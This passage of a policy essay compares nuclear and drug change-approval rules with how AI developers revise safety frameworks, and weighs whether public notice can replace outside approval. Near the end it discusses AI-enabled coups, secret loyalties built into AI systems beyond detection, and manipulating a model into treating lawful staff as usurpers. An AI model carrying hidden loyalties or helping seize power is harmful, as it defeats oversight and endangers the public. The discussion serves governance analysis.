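If a change meets even one criterion, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it. Before the 1999 revision, the test depended partly on whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC, 1999). The NRC replaced that test because operators applied it inconsistently, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026.

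Operators first screen each proposed change for an adverse effect on the function of plant equipment. If they find one, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that each reactor had about 475 screenings and 5 evaluations a year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016). They also estimated that the criteria alone led to about one licence amendment per site every ten years. At a site with one reactor, that is about one amendment for every 50 evaluations and 4,750 screenings.

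Such a low rate could mean that the great majority of changes are harmless, that operators redesign or abandon changes that would need permission, or that they judge their own proposals too leniently. The totals alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Operators must keep a written evaluation of why a change did not need an amendment and send the NRC summaries at least every 24 months. The NRC checks these decisions mostly by having inspectors based at the plants and in regional offices examine a sample of screenings and evaluations.

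The audit found weaknesses even in this long-established system. Less experienced inspectors found the guidance difficult, partly because it did not clearly define "more than minimal". One inspector with over ten years of experience consulted the original rulemaking documents to work out what the phrase meant. The NRC also decided that from October 2016 it would stop reviewing the two-yearly summaries, because it considered inspections sufficient. Some headquarters staff thought the regional offices would take over the reviews, but regional staff had heard nothing official.

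The San Onofre plant in California is the best-known case in which this sorting may have failed. Its operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators in 2009 and 2010 under 50.59, without a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube leaked, revealing unexpected wear, and the plant closed permanently in 2013. Utility Dive reports that a former NRC official told the agency's inspector general that an amendment review might have found the design flaw. This was one person's judgment in hindsight, and the review might also have missed the flaw.

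The later checks had also lapsed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the case in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the inquiry found that staff had documented reviews of only two of the six updates to the plant's safety report over ten years, and had often read the two-yearly summaries late, sometimes after a year or more. NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) listed clearer guidance and more staff training among the agency's responses.

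The NRC now wants to require permission less often. Its July 2026 proposal would let operators use numerical risk estimates, such as the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal. They could also adopt some new calculation methods without prior approval if the NRC had approved their programme for testing such methods. The agency argues that operators may currently need an amendment merely because a more accurate tool differs from the old one (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the agency aimed to consider a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

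### Emergency plans: permission to weaken, notice for the rest

A nuclear plant's emergency plan is more like a safety framework than the plant's equipment is, because both are documents in which an organization says what it will do. The operator can revise the plan under 10 CFR 50.54(q), whose current version dates from the NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011).

An operator needs permission for a change that causes a "reduction in effectiveness" of its emergency plan. The definitions quoted in NRC training slides refer to the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, such as warning the public or measuring a release of radiation. The plan's wording matters only if it affects that capability. An operator that halved the staff on each shift who can measure radiation would probably need permission, while one that added a backup telephone system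 would not.

An operator may change the plan without prior approval only if it has written an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets NRC standards. It must then report the change, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days after the change takes effect. If the change would reduce effectiveness, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, give its reasons and wait for approval before making the change.

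Nuclear operators may give notice after changing a plan, within 30 days, only if the change leaves the plan at least as effective. California gives AI developers the same 30 days for every change to a framework, including one that deletes a central safeguard.

The operator makes the first judgment here too, and reasonable people can disagree about it. For example, an operator might cut a post and argue that new equipment does the same job. Inspectors can read the analysis, but the post may have been empty for weeks by the time they do.

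The NRC has considered dropping the test. Draft wording in the agency's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* would have let operators make all changes without prior approval and report them up to 30 days later. The July 2026 proposal also includes more flexibility for changes to emergency plans. But a newer set of reactor rules, including eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, keeps the term "reduction in effectiveness".

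### Sorting changes by their effect on safety

For the most part, the drug and nuclear rules require only notice for minor or strengthening changes and permission for weakening ones. The rule on emergency plans follows this pattern most closely. Item 5.05 does not follow it, because a company must report a stricter code of ethics in the same way as a looser one.

Some changes, however, require permission even if the company expects them to improve safety, because nobody outside the company has examined their effects. A new drug formula may well be better than the old one, but the FDA has to approve it first. Replacing worn steam generators at a nuclear plant was also meant to be an improvement. An operator needs a license amendment for a change that creates the possibility of a new kind of accident, even if it makes most accidents rarer.

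Operators can also make changes that slightly reduce safety without asking permission, since 50.59 allows increases in risk that are no more than minimal. They must consider earlier changes when they evaluate a new one, but a series of minimal increases could still add up.

In all four fields, the company first decides for itself whether a change needs permission. Regulators could not realistically make all these decisions themselves when each nuclear reactor has 475 screenings a year. The nuclear rules make the operator's decisions more trustworthy by requiring a written evaluation even when it concludes that it does not need permission, so an inspector can examine the reasoning behind a wrong classification. California does not require a developer that considers a change immaterial to record why.

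### What carries over to AI developers

Some past revisions of AI frameworks would be easy to sort this way. OpenAI's move to stricter monitoring in August 2026 would have required only notice. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude insiders with access to model weights from the threats its security standard covers would have required permission, because it reduced the protection against theft that the company had promised.

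Anthropic's earlier change from testing every three months to every six is harder to classify. With less frequent tests, a dangerous capability might go unnoticed for longer, but Anthropic expected the tests to be more thorough. Under a rule like 50.54(q), the company would have had to either show in writing that it would still notice such a capability in time or ask for approval.

An AI regulator would have much less to compare a change with. The NRC has reviewed the safety report that an operator wants to depart from, and the FDA has approved the drug's quality limits. No authority has approved a developer's original framework, so a rule that only restricted weakening would hold each developer to whatever it wrote first and penalise those that had promised most. The EU code's requirement of state-of-the-art safety practices provides a partial baseline, but there is no accepted method for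 calculating whether an edit raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than a minimal amount. Some nuclear inspectors had trouble with that phrase even though their industry has decades of operating data.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the inspectors who work at nuclear plants every day. The EU's AI Office has no staff based at the companies, and no California agency is responsible for reviewing framework changes.

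The NRC and the FDA can require permission for changes because a nuclear plant may not run without a licence and a company may not sell a new drug without approval. Developers need no licence to train or release a frontier model in California or the EU. A legislature that wanted developers to get permission before weakening safeguards would therefore have to create a legal consequence for not getting it, for example by keeping the old framework binding until an approver agreed to the new one.

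AI also changes faster than the older regulated fields, but those fields have ways of handling frequent changes. A reactor design may stay in use for decades, while an AI company may release several models a year and replace its tests just as often. Drug rules let a manufacturer agree with the FDA in advance on how it will test a future change and what results would be acceptable. If the change passes, the manufacturer can often use a quicker procedure. Similarly, an AI developer could get approval for the standard that any replacement test must meet, instead of for each test. This would partly answer Anthropic's objection that the best tests change too often for board approval.

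Another part of 50.54 allows a nuclear plant operator to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. A comparable exception would have let OpenAI isolate its models immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, even if this had conflicted with its framework, but would not have let it loosen a safeguard to meet a launch date.

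## Whether transparency can replace authorization

Drug and nuclear regulators require permission for some changes because publicity alone might not stop a harmful one. People who favour notice rules for AI developers believe that publicity can do the same job at a lower cost. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders learn of a change early enough to act on it.
2. The developer's published reasons allow them to judge it.
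3. Some of them can make a bad change costly for the developer.
4. Developers foresee that cost, so they drop most bad changes and reverse the others before serious harm occurs.
5. Outside approval would add little protection and create worse problems.

If all five premises hold, a duty to publish and justify changes can replace approval. Better drafting could make the premises about timing and reasons true. California and the EU usually allow notice after the change, but a statute could require notice, with evidence, two months before it. Better drafting would help much less with the premises about pressure and deterrence, because they depend on what other people are able and willing to do with a notice.

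### What a change notice contributes to accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information.

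| Part of the definition | Public notice in California | Confidential notice to the EU's AI Office | Approval by an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to explain and justify | For material changes, with no standard for the reasons | For every update, with no standard for the reasons | Before the change, with reasons that satisfy the approver |
| A particular forum | None with the task of reviewing changes | The AI Office | The approver |
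| Questions | Anyone can ask, but only an investigation can compel answers | The office can demand information | The approver can wait until it has answers |
| Judgement | Anyone may judge, and nobody has to | The office may judge, but need not | The approver must decide |
| Consequences | Bad publicity, or a penalty if the developer broke the act | Further investigation, and possibly measures or a fine under the AI Act | Without approval, the old rule stays |

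Bovens argues that "transparency as such is not enough" for accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. California's duty to publish and justify changes has this gap, while the EU code comes closer to meeting his definition.

However, he also counts informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras or losing a reputation. By this standard, a chief executive who has to defend deleting a promise at a legislative hearing is being held to account, even if the legislators cannot restore the promise. A notice can lead to such a hearing by giving legislators something specific to ask about.

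Bovens also regards accountability as mainly retrospective. An actor who expects to answer for a decision may take more care over it, but the forum normally judges the decision afterwards. He counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, so approval can be part of an accountability relationship. Consultation alone, such as OpenAI's survey of over 1,000 people, falls outside such a relationship because the people consulted neither pass judgement nor impose consequences.

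In his 2007 article *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished "opaque" disclosure, which reveals little about how an institution behaves, from "clear" disclosure, which shows what it does. A changelog entry that reads "refined safeguards" is opaque, while an entry stating that the company has cut a test from 1,000 hours to 200 is clear. Clear disclosure can help make an institution answer for its conduct, which Fox called soft accountability. Hard accountability also requires the power to impose sanctions or obtain a remedy, and disclosure does not create that power. Exposure works largely through shame, so it has little effect on an institution that is indifferent to criticism.

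Similarly, Zúñiga's (2018) evidence review for an anti-corruption helpdesk, *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, found that transparency is sometimes a precondition for accountability, but that the link depends on how far the two are designed to support each other. A notice rule therefore needs to be backed by a means of accountability, such as a regulator with powers, a court, or customers who can easily leave.

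### Arguments for relying on transparency

A mistaken rule stays in force while an approver deliberates, which is a considerable drawback for documents as immature as model specifications. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls Anthropic's text "at best a second draft" and thinks it is obviously too early to make it hard to amend. Anthropic also does not intend it to be "a rigid legal document." An approval procedure could itself be a mistake that is hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices about governing a technology can have lasting effects. They used this to argue for assessing risks early, but it also counts against creating a permanent approver before anyone knows what it should examine.

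These are good reasons to keep most of a specification easy to change, but not all of it. A legislature could require approval only for weakening a few named protections and require only notice for other changes. Mowshowitz also attributes part of the US Constitution's power to the difficulty of amending it. A developer that wants people to rely on a rule in a similar way has to make that rule somewhat difficult to change.

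Developers also know best how a change in wording affects a model. According to Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a law article about who should write AI constitutions, Anthropic developed its first constitution partly by trial and error and found that broad principles were remarkably effective at guiding the model. An outsider who insisted on precise legal wording might make the model behave worse.

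But knowing how to achieve a goal is different from having the authority to choose it. An approver could require a model to refuse certain requests in tests and let the developer rewrite the model specification as often as it likes, provided the model still passes. The developer would still need approval to lower the standard.

Publication gives several groups some influence over the developer. Employees can leave for a rival, customers can cancel contracts, investors can replace directors, and legislators can pass a law. A developer that wants to weaken a rule has to consider all of them, whereas under an approval rule it may need to persuade only one body. Published texts can also disclose facts that are awkward for a company. Claude's constitution, for example, discloses that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval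 Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits the document with a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution but was speaking for himself, writes that a public text lets people tell intended behaviour from faults and choose between AIs accordingly.

These groups have interests of their own, which weakens this argument. A customer may welcome a model that refuses less. Investors, and employees who own shares, may gain from a launch that a stricter rule would delay. Legislators often act only after something has gone wrong. Past framework revisions include no clear case of public pressure restoring a loosened rule.

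The argument about concentrated power is harder to answer. If developers needed a government's approval to change model behaviour, that government could influence what very many people read about politics, history and law. Officials might delay a rule that made models more willing to discuss the government's failures, or hint at which answers would speed up a decision. They might also push every developer towards the same text. Carlsmith thinks "a rich ecosystem of different approaches" would help users choose, and a single approver could reduce that variety.

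Such a veto might also violate the free speech protections of the US First Amendment. Abiri considers this objection to a law that would make developers train their models on publicly written principles. On one view, the First Amendment protects the expressive choices of private speakers. The Supreme Court has held that schools may not force pupils to salute the flag, and a federal court in New York protected a search engine's decisions about which results to show. On another view, which Abiri takes from the legal scholar Owen Fiss, the state may counteract private power that distorts public debate. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning when it upheld the fairness doctrine for broadcasters. Abiri thinks it is hard to say which view would prevail.

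These dangers depend on what the authority may decide. If it could only refuse to let a developer weaken one protective rule, it could not write new rules or order a model to praise the government. The developer would have written that rule and would keep control of the rest of the specification. Officials could still abuse this power by demanding favours in return for consent or by classifying an unwelcome edit as a weakening. The speech objection is also stronger for rules on political opinion than for a rule against helping to plan a crime, since US courts do not protect speech that is integral to a crime. The approver need not be part of the government.

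### Objections to relying on transparency

One objection is that notice can come after the change has taken effect. Defenders of transparency can reply that this is a fault in particular laws, which a waiting period would fix. They are right, but a waiting period also delays the change, which weakens their argument about speed. They could keep most of that argument by requiring the wait only for changes that loosen a protection.

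Under a notice rule, the developer also decides whether its own reasons are good enough. Supporters of such a rule can reply that having to write reasons down imposes discipline. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for the view that giving reasons disciplines officials and lets others review their decisions. For example, a manager who cannot state the real reason for a change in a public document may abandon the change.

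However, orderly publication can win more acceptance than it deserves. Abiri cites a study of respondents in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legality made government action seem more legitimate even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This included controversial policies such as online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as having a voice, had a larger effect. The respondents were judging a state, so the result may not apply to companies, but it suggests that a tidy changelog could reassure people about a change without giving them any control over it. Abiri calls the general danger "legitimacy-washing", which includes publishing rules that do not constrain anyone and holding consultations that give nobody a voice.

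Another objection is that notice does not secure the consent of everyone a change could affect. A business that dislikes a new rule can switch suppliers, but the people who would suffer if a model helped someone build a weapon may have no dealings with the developer. Defenders of notice can reply that nobody individually consents to a regulator's decisions either, and that requiring approval only moves the decision to a different small group.

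Citizens can usually vote out the politicians who oversee a regulator, and courts can overturn its decisions, but the public has no such power over a company. Abiri notes that Anthropic acknowledged its outsized role in choosing its model's values, writing that "we wrote the constitution ourselves". He also doubts that a company can solve the problem by creating its own reviewers. In his view, Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can improve how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta having that power. A private panel with a veto over an AI developer would face the same criticism, although it could prevent a harmful change.

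Finally, competitors may weaken their rules one after another. Suppose three leading developers each promise outside testing before a release. The first drops the promise to save time, the second drops it and cites the first, and the third drops it and cites both. Every notice is prompt, accurate and specific, but customers can no longer choose a developer that keeps the promise. OpenAI's clause on rival releases already allows for such a step.

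Defenders of transparency can reply that public notices would let legislators see the decline and set a common minimum. They can add that requiring approval at a single company would not help, because the decline could continue at its rivals. Both points are right, but they support a rule that covers all the leading developers, and transparency would still depend on a legislature acting before the last developer drops its promise.

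### A rule against helping anyone seize power

The arguments for relying on notice are weakest when a rule protects the institutions that would have to respond to the notice. An invented specification might contain this one:

> The model refuses to help any person, company or government seize or keep power by unlawful means. This includes requests from us.

People who try to seize power normally need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Obedient AI systems could do much of these people's work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most dangerous capabilities. Forethought's summary of this work, *AI-enabled coups*, recommends rules against assisting coups in both model specifications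 and government contracts.

Anthropic's constitution already includes something similar. Carlsmith says part of its purpose is to "bind our hands", so that Claude will not help even Anthropic abuse the power it gets from AI. If this works, Anthropic's leaders would be like a general whose officers refuse illegal orders.

But the model cannot stop its developer from removing the rule. Anthropic defines a hard constraint, its strictest kind of rule, as one that applies no matter what users or the businesses deploying Claude tell it. Anthropic can still delete such a rule. According to Carlsmith, Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but should not undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or train a new model. An unofficial critique, *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, also describes conscientious objection as the most Claude may do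 when it disagrees with Anthropic. It adds that the constitution leaves Claude's options unclear when the people in control are illegitimate, for example because they have stolen the model. There are good safety reasons to make a model accept correction, but doing so leaves only people and institutions to protect the rule from repeal.

#### Whether a published rule is a precommitment

People precommit when they limit their own future choices because they expect to choose badly. The philosopher Jon Elster explained this with the story of Ulysses, most fully in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and drowning, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him.

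Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) describes several ways people can bind themselves, including removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and building in a delay that gives them time to reconsider. If a developer can repeal a published rule by giving notice, the penalty for repeal depends on how the public reacts. A waiting period adds a delay. Only a rule that the developer cannot change without someone else's agreement comes close to removing the option, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

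Elster also came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-restraint, since the people who write them often want to bind others. The same is true of a rule against unlawful seizures of power. A company's present leaders may trust themselves but worry about their successors, a new owner, or government pressure. The rule gives little protection against successors who can repeal it just by publishing a blog post.

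Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, criticized the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the song would make him irrational, but citizens who want to change a constitutional right may have changed their minds after further thought. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on a religious belief, gives a friend the key to her library, and asks the friend never to return it, so that no book can make her doubt. A friend who keeps the key sides with her earlier opinion against her later one. Waldron also points out that judges, unlike a rope, interpret the limit and use their own judgement.

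His objection applies to much of a model specification. Reasonable people disagree about how a model should discuss religion or how much risk an adult may take, and the opinions of one company's staff in 2026 should not settle these questions permanently. Reasonable people may also disagree about parts of the rule on seizing power. The rule's word "unlawful" is a poor test in a country whose ruler has just rewritten the law to stay in office, and the rule might stop the model from helping people restore an elected government. A developer could have good reasons to replace the word with "illegitimate" and define that term.

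The objection is much weaker as a defence of a company's freedom to repeal the central prohibition. Waldron defended citizens' right to decide disputed questions democratically, and a company's management has no such right over everyone else. If the prohibition needs revising because people disagree, his argument supports letting a legislature revise it.

Whether a company may change a rule by notice alone should therefore depend on how it has presented the rule. If it presents the rule as its current policy on a product, it can repeal the rule after fair notice, as it can discontinue a feature. If it cites the rule as a reason the public need not fear its power, it is asking people to rely on that limit and should not keep the sole right to remove it. It could either accept a procedure for changing the rule that someone else controls, or tell the public plainly that the rule lasts only as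 long as the company's leaders support it.

#### Publicity and public authorship

Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964), a standard source on why publication matters, argues that a system of rules can fail to be law at all if its rules are secret, retroactive, incomprehensible or constantly changing, or if officials do not follow the rules they have announced. After-the-fact notice has several of these defects, because for up to 30 days people read a rule that the developer has already stopped following and cannot adjust to the new one.

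Prior notice solves that problem, but Fuller's requirements concern how an authority makes and changes rules, not what the rules say. A company meets them if it announces a clear repeal two months in advance and then does exactly what it announced. Fuller believed that openness also makes bad aims harder to pursue, which is partly true. No company would want to announce that its models will now assist coups. It would more likely write that it had aligned its rules on government use with applicable law, and readers might not notice that the rule against assisting coups was gone.

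Abiri treats Fuller's requirements as "thin" legality, which makes power look orderly and can win it some acceptance. "Thick" legality also requires a political community to make the rules through institutions it recognises as its own. A critic writing in Lawfare raised the same issue by asking who has the power to give Anthropic's document constitutional authority.

In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on principles or propose their own. The resulting text emphasised objectivity, accessibility and promoting good behaviour more than Anthropic's own did. But helping to write a text does not by itself give people a right to stop its author from changing it.

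Abiri goes further and proposes that the public first learn about the technology and contribute ideas, that a smaller group of experts and representatives then draft the text away from public pressure, and that voters or an elected body finally ratify it. He borrows this "hourglass" design, with broad participation only at the start and end, from Elster's work on writing constitutions. If a legislature had ratified the rule on seizing power, it would be odd to let a company repeal it alone. The full process would be far too slow for ordinary edits, and Abiri wants to reserve public authorship for systems with important effects on matters such as speech, opportunity or legal decisions.

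### Repealing the rule under four procedures

Suppose a defence ministry offers the invented developer a large contract for a model that carries out any order from its commanders. The developer's leaders decide to delete the rule. They do not know that a few senior officials are considering unlawfully postponing the next election.

| Procedure | Delay | Who can stop the repeal | Main danger of capture | Urgent fixes |
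|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice within 30 days after the change | None | Only the developer | Money or pressure from the ministry, with no second decision-maker | Immediate |
| Notice 60 days before, with public comments | 60 days | The developer, or a court or legislature that acts in time | The developer can ignore comments, and organised interests can dominate them | Need a temporary exception |
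| Consent of an independent body | Weeks or months | The body | Dependence on the developer for money, members or information | Need members on call or a temporary exception |
| Approval by a public authority | Probably months | The authority, and sometimes a court | The government may want the repeal | Need an emergency procedure |

With after-the-fact notice, the ministry could start using the changed model on the first day. The developer may only need to edit the system prompt, and Lawfare notes that these prompts may change rapidly and that some developers keep theirs private. By the time the notice appears on day 30, officials may have used the model to identify opponents or plan arrests. An employee who knew of the change could warn the press earlier, but only by going against the company. After-the-fact notice is the best procedure for urgent corrections because the developer never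 has to wait.

Under the second procedure, the model keeps refusing for 60 days while the public reads a draft and the reasons for it. Abiri supports several parts of such a system, including advance notice of material shifts, statements of reasons, and a duty to respond to people who ask for a change. US government agencies follow a similar procedure when they make regulations, and a court can overturn a regulation if the agency ignored an important objection. A developer that faces no such review could answer every objection and still make the change.

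The waiting period is useful only if someone with power acts during it. Opposition legislators could demand to see the contract, and other governments could threaten to stop buying from the developer. Sixty days is a short time to pass a law, especially if the legislature is not in session. A statute could give legislators more time by letting a committee extend the waiting period once.

If a repeal requires the consent of an independent body, the developer cannot repeal the rule just by announcing it. For example, the body could have nine trustees from several countries, whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, and a repeal could require six votes. Four trustees could then block it, and the rule would also stay if the trustees failed to decide. They could read the contract in confidence, question the ministry and publish their decision with reasons. The developer would also have to need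 their consent to abolish the body or change how it votes. Otherwise it could remove the trustees first and then repeal the rule.

Trustees can still fail, since they may depend on the developer for technical information, come to share its view of the competition, or face threats from the government. The developer can also disregard their decision unless a contract or statute gives it legal force. Trustees could prevent a harmful repeal, but because they would be unelected, they would have a weak claim to settle disputed questions of value for the public. Waldron's point about judges applies to them too, since the public would be relying on the judgement of nine people.

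A public authority has a better claim to decide such questions, can enforce its decision, and can apply the same rule to every developer in its territory. But the ministry in the example is part of the government, and a regulator whose head the president can dismiss would be a poor safeguard against a president who wants to remove the rule. A legislative vote would be safer because the government's opponents also sit in the legislature, though it would be slower and would offer little protection if the governing party voted as a bloc.

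A model used in dozens of countries also raises the question of which country should decide. Abiri acknowledges that international companies may resist adapting their models to each country's requirements and that smaller states may be unable to enforce theirs. If each government could waive the rule within its borders, a government planning to seize unlawful power could waive it for itself.

The best arrangement for this rule would be to require both the trustees' consent and a vote of the legislature to repeal it. The ministry would then have to persuade two groups with different loyalties. This would also limit the danger of a government veto, because the state could keep an existing protection but could not, alone, remove it or write a new instruction for the model.

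A slower procedure would risk keeping a bad rule for too long. A model might wrongly refuse to help an army plan a legitimate exercise, but people could still do that work more slowly without it. If the developer wrongly deleted the rule and officials used the model to take control, later institutions might never be able to reverse the decision. This difference in harm justifies the delay for this rule, but not for most of a specification.

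Urgent problems would still arise. For example, attackers might persuade the model that lawful election staff were usurpers, so that it refused to help them restore a damaged system. The developer could correct this at once by clarifying which facts the model should check, without reducing what the rule forbids. For harder cases, the trustees could allow a narrow exception for a named task, which would expire automatically after two weeks and have every use recorded. The exception should not cover requests from the developer's leaders or from officials trying to extend their time in office.

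None of these procedures constrains a model that departs from its specification. Forethought warns that a chief executive could use AI to build secret loyalties into other AI systems that nobody else could detect. The specification would not change, so there would be no edit to disclose or submit for approval. An approver would therefore need access to training records and the power to have outsiders test the model, and even then it might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Authorization has this limitation as much as notice does, but an approver with that access would be more likely to find the loyalty than readers of a changelog.

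### When notice would be enough

A duty to publish and justify a change could replace outside approval if five conditions held:

- The old rule applies until a waiting period ends, unless the change only makes the rule stricter.
- The reasons include evidence that outsiders can check, or that a regulator can check in confidence.
- A particular person or body outside the company has to read the notice and can do something about it.
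- A bad change would show its effects early, and the developer could undo it before serious harm occurred.
- The people who would bear the harm can avoid it, for example by moving to another developer that has kept the rule.

A legislature can write the waiting period and the evidence requirements into the law, and it can make someone responsible for reading the notices. The other two conditions depend on the kind of risk and on the market, so notice might be enough for a change today but inadequate for the same change after every competitor has made it.

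Transparency can most easily replace authorization when a developer changes a model's tone. Users notice the change quickly, the developer can reverse it, and people who dislike it can switch to another model, so even notice after the change is enough. These conditions are stricter than such a minor change needs.

Whether a developer should need approval to double the interval between safety tests depends on whether it can still restrict access to the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer could restrict access and restore the shorter interval once a test revealed a dangerous ability, so prior notice and a regulator's review of the test results might be enough. If people can download the weights, the developer cannot recall them, and it should need approval before testing less often.

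Repealing the rule against helping someone seize power would fail the conditions on harm, no matter how long the waiting period was. A successful seizure might be impossible to reverse, and citizens could not avoid it by switching to another chatbot. The official responsible for reading the notice might work for the government that wanted the repeal. Prior notice would still be worth requiring alongside approval, because the public could then see the proposed change and object before the approvers voted.
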